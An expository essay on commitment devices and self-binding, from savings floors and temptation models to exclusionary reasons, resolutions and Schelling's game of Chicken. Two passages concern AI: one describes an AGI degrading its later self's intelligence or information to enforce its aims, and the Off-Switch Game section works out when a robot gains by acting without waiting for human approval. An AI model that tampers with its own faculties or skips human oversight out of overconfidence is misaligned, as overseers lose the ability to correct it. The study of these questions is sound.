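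Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which commitment device is best when the need to spend varies by degree. In their model, a person will divide her wealth between spending now, c, and saving, k. Her need to spend is θ, which averages 1 and which only she will learn. Beforehand, she wants to maximise the expected value of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the values of spending and saving. When the time comes, she will maximise θU(c) + βW(k) instead. She can rule out any divisions in advance, and will later choose from the rest.

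They found that the best arrangement always forces everyone above a certain level of need to save the same amount, as a minimum-savings rule does. A person with need θ and bias β will spend exactly as much as she would earlier have wanted to spend with a need of θ/β. If needs that high sometimes occur, her overspending looks the same as spending on a real emergency, and a rule against it would also prevent some justified spending. If θ/β is higher than any need she could have, nothing could justify the spending, so she loses nothing by ruling it out. The best savings floor goes somewhat further and constrains some people whose spending might have been justified.

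Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8. The formula derived by Amador and colleagues implies that the floor should constrain everyone with a need above 1. It should equal what a person would choose beforehand for a need of 1.25, the average among those it constrains. If U and W are both logarithms, this is 44 per cent of each person's wealth. If β is 0.5, the floor should rise to half of each person's wealth and constrain everyone, which leaves no one any discretion.

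A floor alone is the best arrangement only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the cut-off, where F(θ) is the proportion of cases with a need of θ or less and f(θ) is the density of cases at θ. The condition fails if the density falls too quickly as need increases. At a β of 0.5, that means a fall of more than 3 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in need. The person can then do better by also ruling out a band of moderate splurges, because in most cases where they would have chosen something in the band, they will save more instead. When β is close to 1, the condition holds for nearly any distribution of needs.

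An ordinary illiquid asset can supply the floor, since the person can put part of her wealth in it and keep the rest at hand. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, had already modelled an asset that its owner must arrange to sell one period before she can spend the proceeds. He suggested that financial innovation may have lowered saving in the United States by making such assets easier to cash in, which removed a form of commitment. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, used Amador and colleagues' model to show that the best contract can include a withdrawal penalty, even though the penalty is a pure loss from the standpoint of the person choosing the contract. Many people do withdraw early and pay, but this doesn't prove that the device has failed, since Ambrus and Egorov cite evidence that a sudden need for cash is a major reason.

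Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for governments that tend to overspend, in economies where one year's shock carries over into the next. A fiscal constitution can limit the deficit, but it cannot cover every contingency.

### Temptation without a change of mind

In the models so far, binding helps because the agent would otherwise do something it now opposes. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2001), the agent's preferences never change and it would resist temptation, but it still does better with a smaller menu.

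Their example is lunch. In the morning a woman chooses a restaurant, and with it a menu A. At lunchtime she chooses a dish from that menu. Her morning value for the menu is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u measures how good a dish is when she has no alternative, and v measures how strongly it will tempt her. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between v for the most tempting dish on the menu and v for the dish she eats.

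Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10 to her, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 4. If both are on offer, she eats the vegetarian dish, because its u and v add up to 10 and the hamburger's add up to 7. But having to resist the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, from 10 to 7. She should therefore give up as much as 3 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve hamburgers, even though she would never have ordered one. If v for the hamburger were 8, she would eat it, and the full menu would be worth 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

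The earlier argument that extra options can do no harm assumed that an agent can ignore them without effort, which this agent cannot do. We could not detect the problem from what she eats, because she chooses the vegetarian dish whether or not the hamburger is on the menu. A person who always resists temptation may therefore still have good reason to buy a commitment device.

The formula depends on an assumption called Set Betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines them must be no better than A and no worse than B. This means that only the most tempting item makes a menu worse for her. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptation might build up as the menu grows, or vary at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation. A dieter might be able to bear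 a menu of salad and cake, or one of salad and crisps, but find a menu with all three worse than either. This objection affects the formula more than the basic point, since temptation that builds up would be another reason to prefer a short menu.

Amador and colleagues extend their results to agents of this kind. The best arrangement still includes a minimum-savings rule, which now also spares people the effort of resisting temptation.

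### Which self has the authority?

In the example with rewards of 6 and 10, binding is worth 2 to the agent by its standards today but leaves it 1 worse off by its standards tomorrow. Strotz doubted that anyone could say which standards should count. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers with a family estate. Each year the eldest decides how to share out the income, then dies, and the next brother takes over. The brother in charge may want to put the money in an irrevocable trust, but an outsider has no obvious reason to side with him against the later brothers.

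One argument for the earlier self is that it has less at stake. It gives equal weight to tomorrow and the day after, whereas tomorrow's self favours tomorrow. Most of the other selves often agree with it, too. Gold points out that in the cinema example, missing the last film is the worst outcome for every Saturday's self except the third's, for whom it is the second worst. Only the first Saturday's self would prefer to write the report in a later week.

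But an earlier self is not always impartial. Someone who borrows for a spree tonight and signs a contract to repay the loan from next year's wages is also binding her later selves. Strotz would let a person fix how she divides her resources between 1960 and 1970, so long as the arrangement starts a couple of years after she makes it and nothing unexpected is likely to happen. He was much more worried about binding that brings immediate pleasure and leaves the sacrifice for later. His rule seems right, and it means that an earlier self gets its authority from being far from the temptation, not from coming first.

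There are also reasons to leave the choice to the later self, which knows whether there is an emergency and has to live with the result. Strotz himself held that it is not rational to keep following a plan just because it once looked best. The later self also has no say in the arrangement that binds it, which may be one reason why the common law, as Strotz noted, refuses to enforce many contracts of this sort, such as selling oneself into bondage.

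Strotz observed that people who precommit should expect to regret it, at least for a while, since otherwise they would have had no need to precommit. An agent can therefore be expected to regret a good commitment as well as a mistaken one, so its regret does not settle whether it should have bound itself. The regret deserves more weight if it comes from a change of judgement rather than of desire, because the later judgement might be the better one.

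Gul and Pesendorfer's model avoids the conflict by giving the agent one set of preferences throughout. Removing a temptation therefore makes her unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's model removing an option never produces a clear gain, because some later self loses by it. However, they also show that if self-control becomes so difficult that she always gives in, she behaves the same way as Strotz's agent. In that case, nobody could tell from a person's choices whether a device has helped her or has helped one of her selves at the expense of another.

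Gold thinks decision theory leaves out the person who lasts through all of these moments. In her account, each momentary self can identify with that person, ask what "we" should do, as a team member might, and then do its part. Authority would then belong to the person over time. This answer is attractive if the identification survives temptation. But Gold describes identification as a psychological process, and someone who cannot rely on it happening will still need a commitment device.

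### Trials of commitment devices

Economists have offered people commitment devices to see who accepts them and what happens next. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to design a savings account that restricted withdrawals. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and a month later offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. According to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, another group received only marketing and a third served as a comparison.

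The accounts raised savings. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who got the offer than in the comparison group, although Innovations for Poverty Action reports that only about half of the clients with accounts had deposited money by then. The accounts also seem to have given women more say at home. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer raised an index of women's decision-making power by 0.14 to 0.25 standard deviations.

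Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher device, also in the Philippines. Smokers who signed the contract paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Even so, those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not, and a surprise test at twelve months still showed the effect. If the offer helped only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. This is strong evidence that a device can work, because the study assigned the offer at random and measured the outcome with a chemical test.

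A commitment device can also do harm. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes a Philippine trial by the economist Anett John of two kinds of savings account, one with regular instalments and one that restricted withdrawals. John found that the accounts raised savings on average, but that 55 per cent of the instalment clients, who had chosen their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it, defaulted and paid the penalty.

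The earlier example shows how an agent could sign a contract and then break it. With β at 0.5, an immediate fine has to be more than 1 to make the agent wait for the 10. Suppose the agent thinks its β is 0.55. It expects to value the 10 at 5.5 tomorrow, so it concludes that a fine of 0.6 will be enough. The next day, it values the 10 at only 5 and the early reward, minus the fine, at 5.4, so it takes the early reward and pays the fine. By today's standards that is worth 2.7, less than the 3 it would have had without the contract. A larger fine would have made the contract useful, but the agent slightly overestimated its own patience and lost by signing. An agent that believed its β was 1 would have avoided this loss, because it would never have signed the contract.

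More than half of the clients broke plans that they had designed themselves, so misjudgement is a likely explanation for many of the defaults, and it is the one John favours. Some clients will have had real emergencies, though, so not every default is a mistake of this kind.

If people chose commitment because they understood their own weaknesses, those who choose it should mostly be those who need it. In the bank trial, Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this, as women whose survey answers showed more patience about distant trade-offs than about immediate ones were more likely to open the account. Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found much less support in an experiment with 1,248 gym members. Many members accepted contracts that penalized them for going too seldom and had no financial benefit, and they then exercised more. But about half of those who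 accepted such a contract also accepted one that penalized them for going too often.

It is hard to see how someone could need protection from both too little exercise and too much. Carrera and colleagues conclude that much of the demand for commitment reflects confusion or noise in how people value the contracts. Whether a person accepted a contract had little to do with the researchers' estimates of how inconsistent she was or thought she was. Giving people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. The researchers estimate that the contracts left people worse off on average, and that subsidising gym visits would have raised attendance by the same amount at a lower cost to society.

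Gym contracts and savings accounts differ in many ways, so the result may not carry over from one to the other. But it does show that buying a commitment device is poor evidence that the buyer will benefit. A bank or gym that wanted to know whether its contracts help would have to look at what happened to the people who signed them.

Laibson (2018) identifies a "commitment puzzle", roughly that theory predicts more demand for commitment than people show. Naivety would explain part of the gap, and Strotz's point about uncertainty another part. Laibson also considers commitment that comes from other people, which he calls private paternalism. He quotes a description of factory discipline, in which workers give up control of their day to an employer in return for a wage. Someone who took such a job for the money might benefit from being bound without having sought it.

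### Handicapping one's later self

A program that could rewrite itself might be able to change how it discounts the future, which people can do little about. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. They think its preferences might well be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are, and because it might inherit its preferences from people.

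Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, a reward of 16 on Tuesday is worth 8 to it and a reward of 30 on Wednesday is worth 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the same rewards are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. The agent could prevent this reversal by changing its discount factor on Monday to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday it would then still value the rewards at 8 and 10, and it would wait.

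The agent's designers may have blocked the rewrite, or the agent may have other aims that count against it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent might then reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or restrict or corrupt the information that self receives. The weakened self would share most of the earlier self's aims, and would know what the earlier self had wanted and that it had been a much better judge of what to do. So it might follow the old instructions rather than risk a bad decision of its own. On Tuesday the agent gains only 1 by disobeying, so it would obey if it expected to lose more than that through its own poor judgement.

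Unlike Ulysses, this agent would damage its own later judgement, and it would then have to rely on what remained of that judgement to recognise that obeying was wise. Miller and Yampolskiy note that the method fails if the later self may face too many different situations for the earlier self to say in advance what to do in each likely one, and that a less intelligent self may simply make bad decisions. The method might work for an agent with a short and predictable task, but blocking the one option it expects to misuse would probably work as well and leave it able to notice if something went wrong.

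## When should an agent that is unsure of its reasons stop itself from thinking again?

An agent can distrust its later choices even if it doesn't expect its desires to change. Suppose a woman has decided to take a job in another city and has a week before she signs the contract. She may be unsure whether the firm will survive, which is doubt about facts. She may be unsure how much her career matters to her compared with living near her friends, which is doubt about her values. Or she may be unsure how well she will reason on the last night, when she expects to be tired and anxious.

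Only the third kind of doubt is a direct reason to stop deliberating now. Doubt about facts is normally a reason to find out more, since by Good's theorem free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. Doubt about values similarly seems to be a reason to reflect. But both remedies depend on how well the agent will reason later, because it must still draw the right conclusion from what it learns or reflects on.

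### How good the later judgement has to be

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, puts a figure on this. Suppose act A has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10, while not acting is worth 0. If the agent binds itself to A, it expects 6 − 4, or 2. If it leaves the question open, its later self will think again at a cost of c and judge whether A is good or bad. The later self will be right with probability q, whichever is true, and will do A only if it judges A to be good. It gains 10 when A is good and it sees this, and loses 10 when A is bad and it fails to see this. Leaving the question open is therefore worth

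0.6q × 10 − 0.4(1 − q) × 10 − c = 10q − 4 − c

Binding is better when q is below 0.6 + c/10. If thinking lowers the payoff by 1, the later self has to be right more than 70 per cent of the time to be worth consulting.

In general, if the agent gives A a probability p of being good, where p is at least a half, and the stakes are s either way, binding is better when the later self's chance of being right, q, is below p + c/s. Thinking again is therefore worthwhile only if the later self would be right more often than the agent would be if it went ahead. An agent that is already 90 per cent sure of its plan does better to bind itself than to consult a later self who is right 85 per cent of the time.

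However, this later self follows its judgement whatever its quality, which a well-calibrated self, whose confidence matched its reliability, would not do. Suppose q is 0.55 and the calibrated self judges A to be bad. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that A is good falls only from 0.6 to 0.27/0.49, or about 0.55. A is still worth about 1, so the calibrated self does it anyway. It will abandon A only if q is above 0.6, which is exactly when abandoning A on its judgement has the higher expected value. If thinking uses no time or other resources, the calibrated agent can expect at least 2 whatever the value of q, so binding itself is never better than leaving the question open.

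Doubt alone therefore never gives an agent reason to bind itself. It has reason to do so only if thinking again uses up something it values, or if it expects its later self to trust itself too much. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a calibrated agent could see that thinking again wasn't worthwhile and not start. With c at 1, the options compare as follows.

| How often the later self is right | Bind to A | Think and follow the judgement | Think and discount a weak judgement | Think only if it repays the cost |
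|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Binding never does better than the last column. It can help an agent that cannot otherwise stop thinking, such as someone who would lie awake all week going over the decision. It helps most if the agent would also trust its late-night conclusions too much.

The agent has to estimate q in advance, and it can be wrong in either direction. Suppose thinking is free. If the woman puts her later reliability at 0.5 when it is really 0.9, she will bind herself, for an expected payoff of 2 instead of 5. If she puts it at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she will leave the question open, for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 2. In this example, too much self-distrust loses her three times as much as too little.

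### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has assessed one's other evidence. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a case adapted from Adam Elga. A cargo pilot flying to Philadelphia gets a message asking whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles instead. At first, she thinks it is as likely as not. She knows that her dials and gauges strongly support one answer or the other, so she works out what they mean and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, for the past several minutes. Everything seems normal to pilots with hypoxia, but they do no better than chance at this sort of reasoning. She is not in fact hypoxic and she reasoned well, but she has every reason to believe ground control.

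Many philosophers think her confidence should go back to 0.5, though others, including Weatherson, argue against this. Schoenfield first shows how such a retreat works for an ordinary instrument. If P is the probability of a claim beforehand and r is how often the instrument is right, then after a positive reading the probability should be

P × r / [P × r + (1 − P)(1 − r)]

When r is 0.5, this equals P. Someone who was 0.8 confident that a wall was red, saw it as red, and then learned that her colour vision was no better than chance should go back to 0.8. The calibrated later self in the model uses the same formula.

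The formula is harder to apply to reasoning. Before take-off, the pilot would have thought that the state of her brain during the flight didn't affect whether those dial readings meant enough fuel. The standard Bayesian rule then implies that she should keep her confidence despite the warning. By her earlier standards, she should even expect to be less accurate if she heeds the warning.

Treating the pilot's reasoning as an instrument that detects what the readings support is a possible solution, but it raises a difficulty. If she ought to be undecided until she consults the instrument, then the readings by themselves support neither answer, and she could see that her conclusion that they support "enough fuel" is false. Schoenfield suggests separating what the pilot would think after long reflection from what she thinks at a given instant. At a given instant, she normally treats her reflective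 opinion as an expert's, but she stops doing so when she hears about the hypoxia. The model above avoids the difficulty in a similar way, since the later self judges whether A is good, not what it is rational to believe.

If the pilot heeds ground control, she can discount her conclusion and fly to Philadelphia without having bound herself. But a pilot impaired enough to misread the gauges may also be impaired enough to dismiss the warning. An airline that expected this could order its pilots to keep to their original destination after any such call. Under that rule, a pilot who had enough fuel and had reasoned well would sometimes have to turn back, as in this case. In other work, Schoenfield distinguishes the best procedure to follow from the best procedure to *plan* to follow. The second seems right for an agent choosing what to bind itself to, because the agent has to allow for how badly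 it might carry out the first.

### Reasons to ignore reasons

The airline's order would give its pilots what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore defines this as "a reason not to act for certain reasons" and lists the many things Raz used it to explain, including promises, oaths, decisions and deference to experts.

Raz's own example, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), is Ann, who doubts her judgement. Late one evening, a friend offers her a complicated investment, and she has to answer by midnight. She has all the documents, but after a long day she is too tired to trust herself to assess them. She turns the offer down because she is in no state to decide on its merits, without claiming that it is a bad investment.

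Suppose the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and that it gains 10 if good and loses 20 if bad. Investing without studying the papers has an expected value of −5, so declining is better. If Ann studies them while tired, is right six times in ten and acts on her conclusion, her expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 20, or −1. After a good night's sleep, she might be right nine times in ten, which would raise it to 3.5. But if she studied the papers tonight and allowed properly for her tiredness, she would lose only the effort. Even if she concluded that the investment was good, she would give that conclusion a 0.6 chance of being right, value investing at −2, and decline. So she benefits from refusing to study the papers tonight only if studying them takes effort or if she would trust her conclusion without allowing for her tiredness.

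An obvious objection is that it is irrational to ignore good reasons, and the facts about the investment are as relevant at midnight as the next morning. Adams explains in *In defense of exclusionary reasons* that Raz thought an exclusionary reason leaves the excluded reasons valid and unbeaten, and only forbids the agent to act on them. A judge who has to impose a minimum sentence may see strong grounds for leniency. She ought in one sense to be lenient and in another to apply the rule, which is why she regrets the sentence she passes. Ann could feel the same regret if the investment did well.

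Adams rejects this version because it makes exclusion a matter of motives, and people cannot choose which reason will move them in the way they can choose what to do. On his own account, an excluded reason does not count at all towards a certain kind of choice, just as an American court disregards a confession that the police obtained illegally, however convincing it is. He contrasts this with a reason that no longer holds because the facts have changed. A hamburger with something rotten in it is no longer tasty, whereas a vegetarian can admit that a hamburger is tasty and still give its taste no weight.

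Neither of these descriptions fits Ann very well. Her tiredness makes her a poor judge, but it does not make the investment any worse or make profit irrelevant to her choice.

Other critics think the concept is unnecessary. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that exclusionary reasons are never needed in deliberation under objective norms of practical reasoning. Piller (2006), in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, argues that reasons for having an attitude can explain Raz's cases equally well. The figures for Ann partly support the critics, since she can decline without excluding anything, by giving her late-night conclusion only the weight it deserves.

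Still, she may find it easier to obey the rule "don't open the papers tonight" than the rule "open them, but discount whatever you conclude". The objection about ignoring good reasons is much weaker for someone who can follow only the first rule, because she would weigh those reasons badly if she considered them.

Raz's theory of authority rests on a similar comparison. As Adams describes it, someone has authority over an agent when the agent is more likely to do what its reasons support by obeying than by following its own judgement. If thinking takes no time or effort, the model gives the same test, with an order in place of the earlier plan. Raz also recognised that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which the model leaves out. The woman with the job offer might reasonably want to choose for herself even if her sister would be right more often.

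### Leaving the work to an earlier self

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, uses Raz's idea to explain how ordinary decisions work. When an agent decides on Monday what to do on Friday, it in effect delegates Friday's thinking to its Monday self. On Friday the decision gives it a reason to act and a reason to disregard everything else that bears on the choice. Raz called this combination a protected reason. The agent normally accepts it just by not questioning it, and so avoids deliberating again. Unlike Odysseus tied to the mast, the agent stays in control and can set the decision aside whenever it has grounds to.

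Ferrero sets out four conditions for relying on an earlier decision:

- The earlier self did not suffer from a disqualifying defect such as irrationality or weakness of will.
- The conditions for deliberating have not improved since then.
- The earlier self decided from the standpoint the agent has now, meaning its present concerns, values and preferences.
- The agent can reasonably expect that it would reach the same conclusion if it deliberated now under conditions as good as the earlier ones, and without any defect of reasoning it has at the moment.

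The last condition covers agents like Ann. A nervous or exhausted agent might well reach a different conclusion if it thought again, but this does not count against the earlier decision. The agent should ask what it would conclude if it were as clear-headed as when it first decided.

These conditions mostly agree with the model. If the later self would only repeat the earlier reasoning, the agent would lose c by thinking again and change nothing. If the later self would reason worse and trust the result, the loss would be larger. The agent should reopen the question if its circumstances for thinking have improved, though Ferrero adds in a footnote that an improvement is irrelevant if it would not affect the conclusion. The model is slightly stricter, because the improvement must also be worth losing c.

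Delegation of this kind has an advantage over a penalty or a public pledge. Ferrero points out that a penalty gives the agent a reason to go ahead even if the original decision was wrong. A decision adds no such reason, so the agent is free to change course if it discovers a mistake. But it might not discover the mistake. Ferrero accepts this as an unavoidable risk of delegating, because an agent that kept checking whether its decision was still sound would have to do the very work it meant to avoid. He asks only that it stay alert to the most obvious signs of trouble.

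The protection is weakest for the agents that need it most, because the later self decides whether the conditions hold. A later self that overrates its own judgement will tend to think that its circumstances have improved. For example, a hypoxic pilot who feels well would see no reason to defer to what she decided on the ground.

The third condition matters when the agent expects its values to change. Verbeek thinks his Ulysses, on the way home past the bar, has good reason to decide in advance because he suspects, but is not certain, that his later preferences will not reflect the real value of an evening there. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that older boys do not. Mark can predict a change in his preferences as confidently as Ulysses can, but he has no reason to think he will judge badly at sixteen, when different things may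 be good for him. He should therefore not commit himself now to avoiding girls.

An agent may find it hard to tell which of the two it resembles, because any later preference it does not share now can look like a mistake. It needs evidence about the later judgement other than its own dislike of the result. Ulysses might remember how often he has regretted such evenings, but Mark knows of no similar evidence.

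### When temptation changes the judgement

People often guard against temptation just by making a resolution. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defines resolutions as intentions that are partly meant to defeat inclinations the agent fears it may come to have. Someone who drops a resolution because of the desire it was meant to defeat may be weak-willed, depending on whether it was reasonable to give up. Dropping a plan to eat at one restaurant because you now fancy another is merely fickle. Holton gives the example of a person who resolves, out of curiosity, to go two days without water. After one day he is far thirstier than he had imagined, and carrying on would just be stubborn.

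Resolutions are harder to defend because tempted people don't always know they are about to do the wrong thing. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, quotes Holton's claim that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" and normally makes people change their minds about what is best. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette comes to think that one more would be fine.

In the model, let A be giving up cigarettes today. Suppose that the later self would be right 90 per cent of the time if it were clear-headed, and that thinking again takes no time or effort. Leaving the question open is then worth 5. If there is also a probability t that temptation will make the later self judge against A whatever the truth is, that value falls to 5(1 − t), and binding is better once t is above 0.6. A later self that knew about this risk would discount its own verdict against A, and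 would give up cigarettes anyway if t were above 0.6. But the smoker may not recognise that temptation produced the new opinion.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) presents the puzzle of how, without any outside device, it can be rational for an agent to keep a resolution not to smoke once it judges that it should smoke one last time. Holton answers that a resolution gives the agent a reason not to reconsider. The agent never reaches the new judgement, so it never has to act against it. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the similar example of a diver on a high board who resolves to stop deliberating and jump.

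On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do the act with an intention not to be moved by temptation. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. A smoker who can persuade herself that one cigarette is harmless can also persuade herself that reconsidering is harmless. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the same objection to accounts that use a second-order desire instead. Even if the agent has extra reasons for that desire, temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the extra ones will not be enough.

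*Rational Resoluteness* offers another solution, in which the agent treats its earlier judgement like that of another person who disagrees with it. The calibrated later self in the model does something similar: it starts from the earlier self's 0.6, adds its own contrary opinion, weighted by its reliability, and may well still favour A. This avoids the charge of irrationality because the agent ignores nothing. But it helps only if the smoker can remember, with a cigarette in front of her, that her present opinion is the less reliable one.

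A resolution should also allow for new information. Holton does not count it as weakness of will to give up a resolution because one now believes it rested on a false premise, unless that belief is a rationalisation produced by the desire the resolution was meant to resist. This suggests reopening the question only for kinds of reasons one did not foresee. A smoker who has resolved to quit can think again if she hears that her test results were mixed up, but not if it occurs to her that this has been an unusually stressful week, since she could have predicted that thought when she made the resolution.

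Keeping a resolution also takes effort. Holton argues that willpower is a distinct faculty, and cites evidence that people who act against their inclinations show bodily signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. If this effort reduces the value of the smoker's resolution from 2 to 1, throwing the cigarettes away may be the better method.

### The case for thinking about one's values first

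London and Mohseni (2025) seem to defend the opposite advice in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for doubt about values, showing that an agent that pauses to refine its values before acting can expect to gain.

By refining, they mean distinguishing different ways of doing something that the agent had so far treated as a single act. Suppose the agent currently thinks that A is its best option. It then sees that A could take one of two forms, worth u₁ and u₂. Let m be the probability that doing A would have meant the first form. The theorem has two main conditions. The first is a reflection principle, which requires that A's present value equal the value the agent expects it to have after reflection:

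U(A) = E[m·u₁ + (1 − m)·u₂]

The second is that the agent thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ. The proof also assumes that m is never 0 or 1. The larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average of them, so an agent that can choose the better form expects more than U(A).

Suppose the woman values the new job at 2. She then realises that she could either move outright or keep a room near her friends and commute. She thinks that one of these is worth 6 and the other −2, but does not yet know which, and without further thought she would be equally likely to end up with either. If reflection tells her which is better, she gains 4. If she would still pick the worse arrangement with probability e, her choice after reflection has an expected value of 6 − 8e, which is more than 2 as long as e is below a half. Her judgement therefore only needs to be slightly better than chance, because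 her original plan did not favour either arrangement. In the first model, her judgement had to be right more than 60 per cent of the time to improve on the original plan, which was already right 60 per cent of the time.

Reflection can also help when values conflict. An agent torn between honesty and compassion might find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and more compassionate than any option it had considered, so it would not need to decide how much each value is worth. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an act. They extend the point to bargaining with the example of an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In their bargaining model, both sides can expect to gain from such reflection if they might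 turn out to value the parts differently.

The theorem does not apply to most of the agents in this section who have reason to stop thinking. A smoker who knows that temptation will make her undervalue quitting expects her later valuation to be lower, on average, than her present one, so she violates the reflection principle. London and Mohseni also set aside changes like Mark's, in which experience transforms what someone wants. They study an agent that is working out more precisely what it already cares about.

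The main theorem also assumes that reflection is free. When each round costs c and brings a smaller gain than the last, London and Mohseni show that the agent should continue only while the next expected gain is at least c. If the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and each round costs 1.5, the agent should reflect twice and stop, for an expected net gain of 3. Their slogan, "refine, then maximize", fits well with binding. An agent that expects its judgement to get worse should reflect while it still reasons well, and only then bind itself to its conclusion.

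### Letting a better judge decide

An agent that doubts its own reasoning can also leave the decision to someone else. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled a robot that is supposed to serve a human but is unsure how much the human would value a certain act. The robot can perform the act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

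Let U be the act's value to the human, and let switching the robot off have value 0. If the robot decides by itself, the most it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits for a human who knows U and chooses accordingly, it can expect E[max(U, 0)], which is never less, and is more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. So the robot's own estimates give it a reason not to disable the off switch. With the figures used earlier, acting at once has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of 6.

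The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human is right with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, so the robot gains 10q − 6 by waiting, which is zero when q is 0.6. This is the same calculation as before, with the human in place of the later self. If asking takes up time worth c, q must be more than 0.6 + c/10 for the robot to gain by waiting.

The robot's reason to wait also depends on its uncertainty. If it gives the act a 0.95 chance of being good, a human who is right nine times in ten is no longer worth consulting. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot would reach the same conclusion. The robot can also go wrong by underrating the human. If it thinks the human is right 55 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80 per cent, it will act at once for an expected payoff of 2, when waiting would have given an expected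 payoff of 4.

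## When does it pay to be seen to have no choice?

An agent with steady preferences and sound judgement can still gain by giving up an option if other people's choices depend on what they expect it to do. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) explains this through haggling in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Within some range, any price is better for both sides than no sale, so each side would give way if it were sure that the other would not. A bargainer who cannot give way therefore gets the better price. Schelling calls it a paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

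### A game of Chicken

A man and a woman speed towards each other in separate cars down the middle of a road. Each can swerve or drive on. The table gives his payoff first and hers second.

| | She swerves | She drives on |
|---|---|---|
| He swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| He drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If he expects her to swerve, he should drive on, and if he expects her to drive on, he should swerve. So in two outcomes, one driver swerves, the other drives on, and neither would gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such outcomes equilibria. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and nothing in the game determines which will occur.

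There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 1/3. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3, the same as driving on (5 × 1/3 = 5/3). The drivers crash with probability 4/9.

Now suppose he locks his steering wheel while she watches. She will get 1 if she swerves and 0 if she doesn't, so she swerves. He gets 5, and she gets 1 instead of 5/3. The option to swerve was bad for him only because she knew he would use it if she drove on. The earlier result that removing options never helps assumed that removing them changes nothing else, but here her choice depends on which options he has.

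He could also keep the option of swerving but attach a penalty to it. If the penalty were just over 1, he would drive on no matter what she did. She would know this and swerve, so he would never incur the penalty.

### What can go wrong with a commitment

In a game of chicken, a driver who wants to win by locking his steering wheel has to do it before the other driver locks hers. If hers is already locked, he gets a payoff of 1 by swerving, and locking his own wheel causes a crash. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. The first person to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the two bargain by letter, both may sign incompatible binding offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

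She also has to see the commitment. If he locks the wheel and she does not notice, she will still swerve a third of the time, so he expects 5/3 as before and has lost the ability to react. If she were sure that he would swerve, she would drive on, and they would crash, leaving him with 0.

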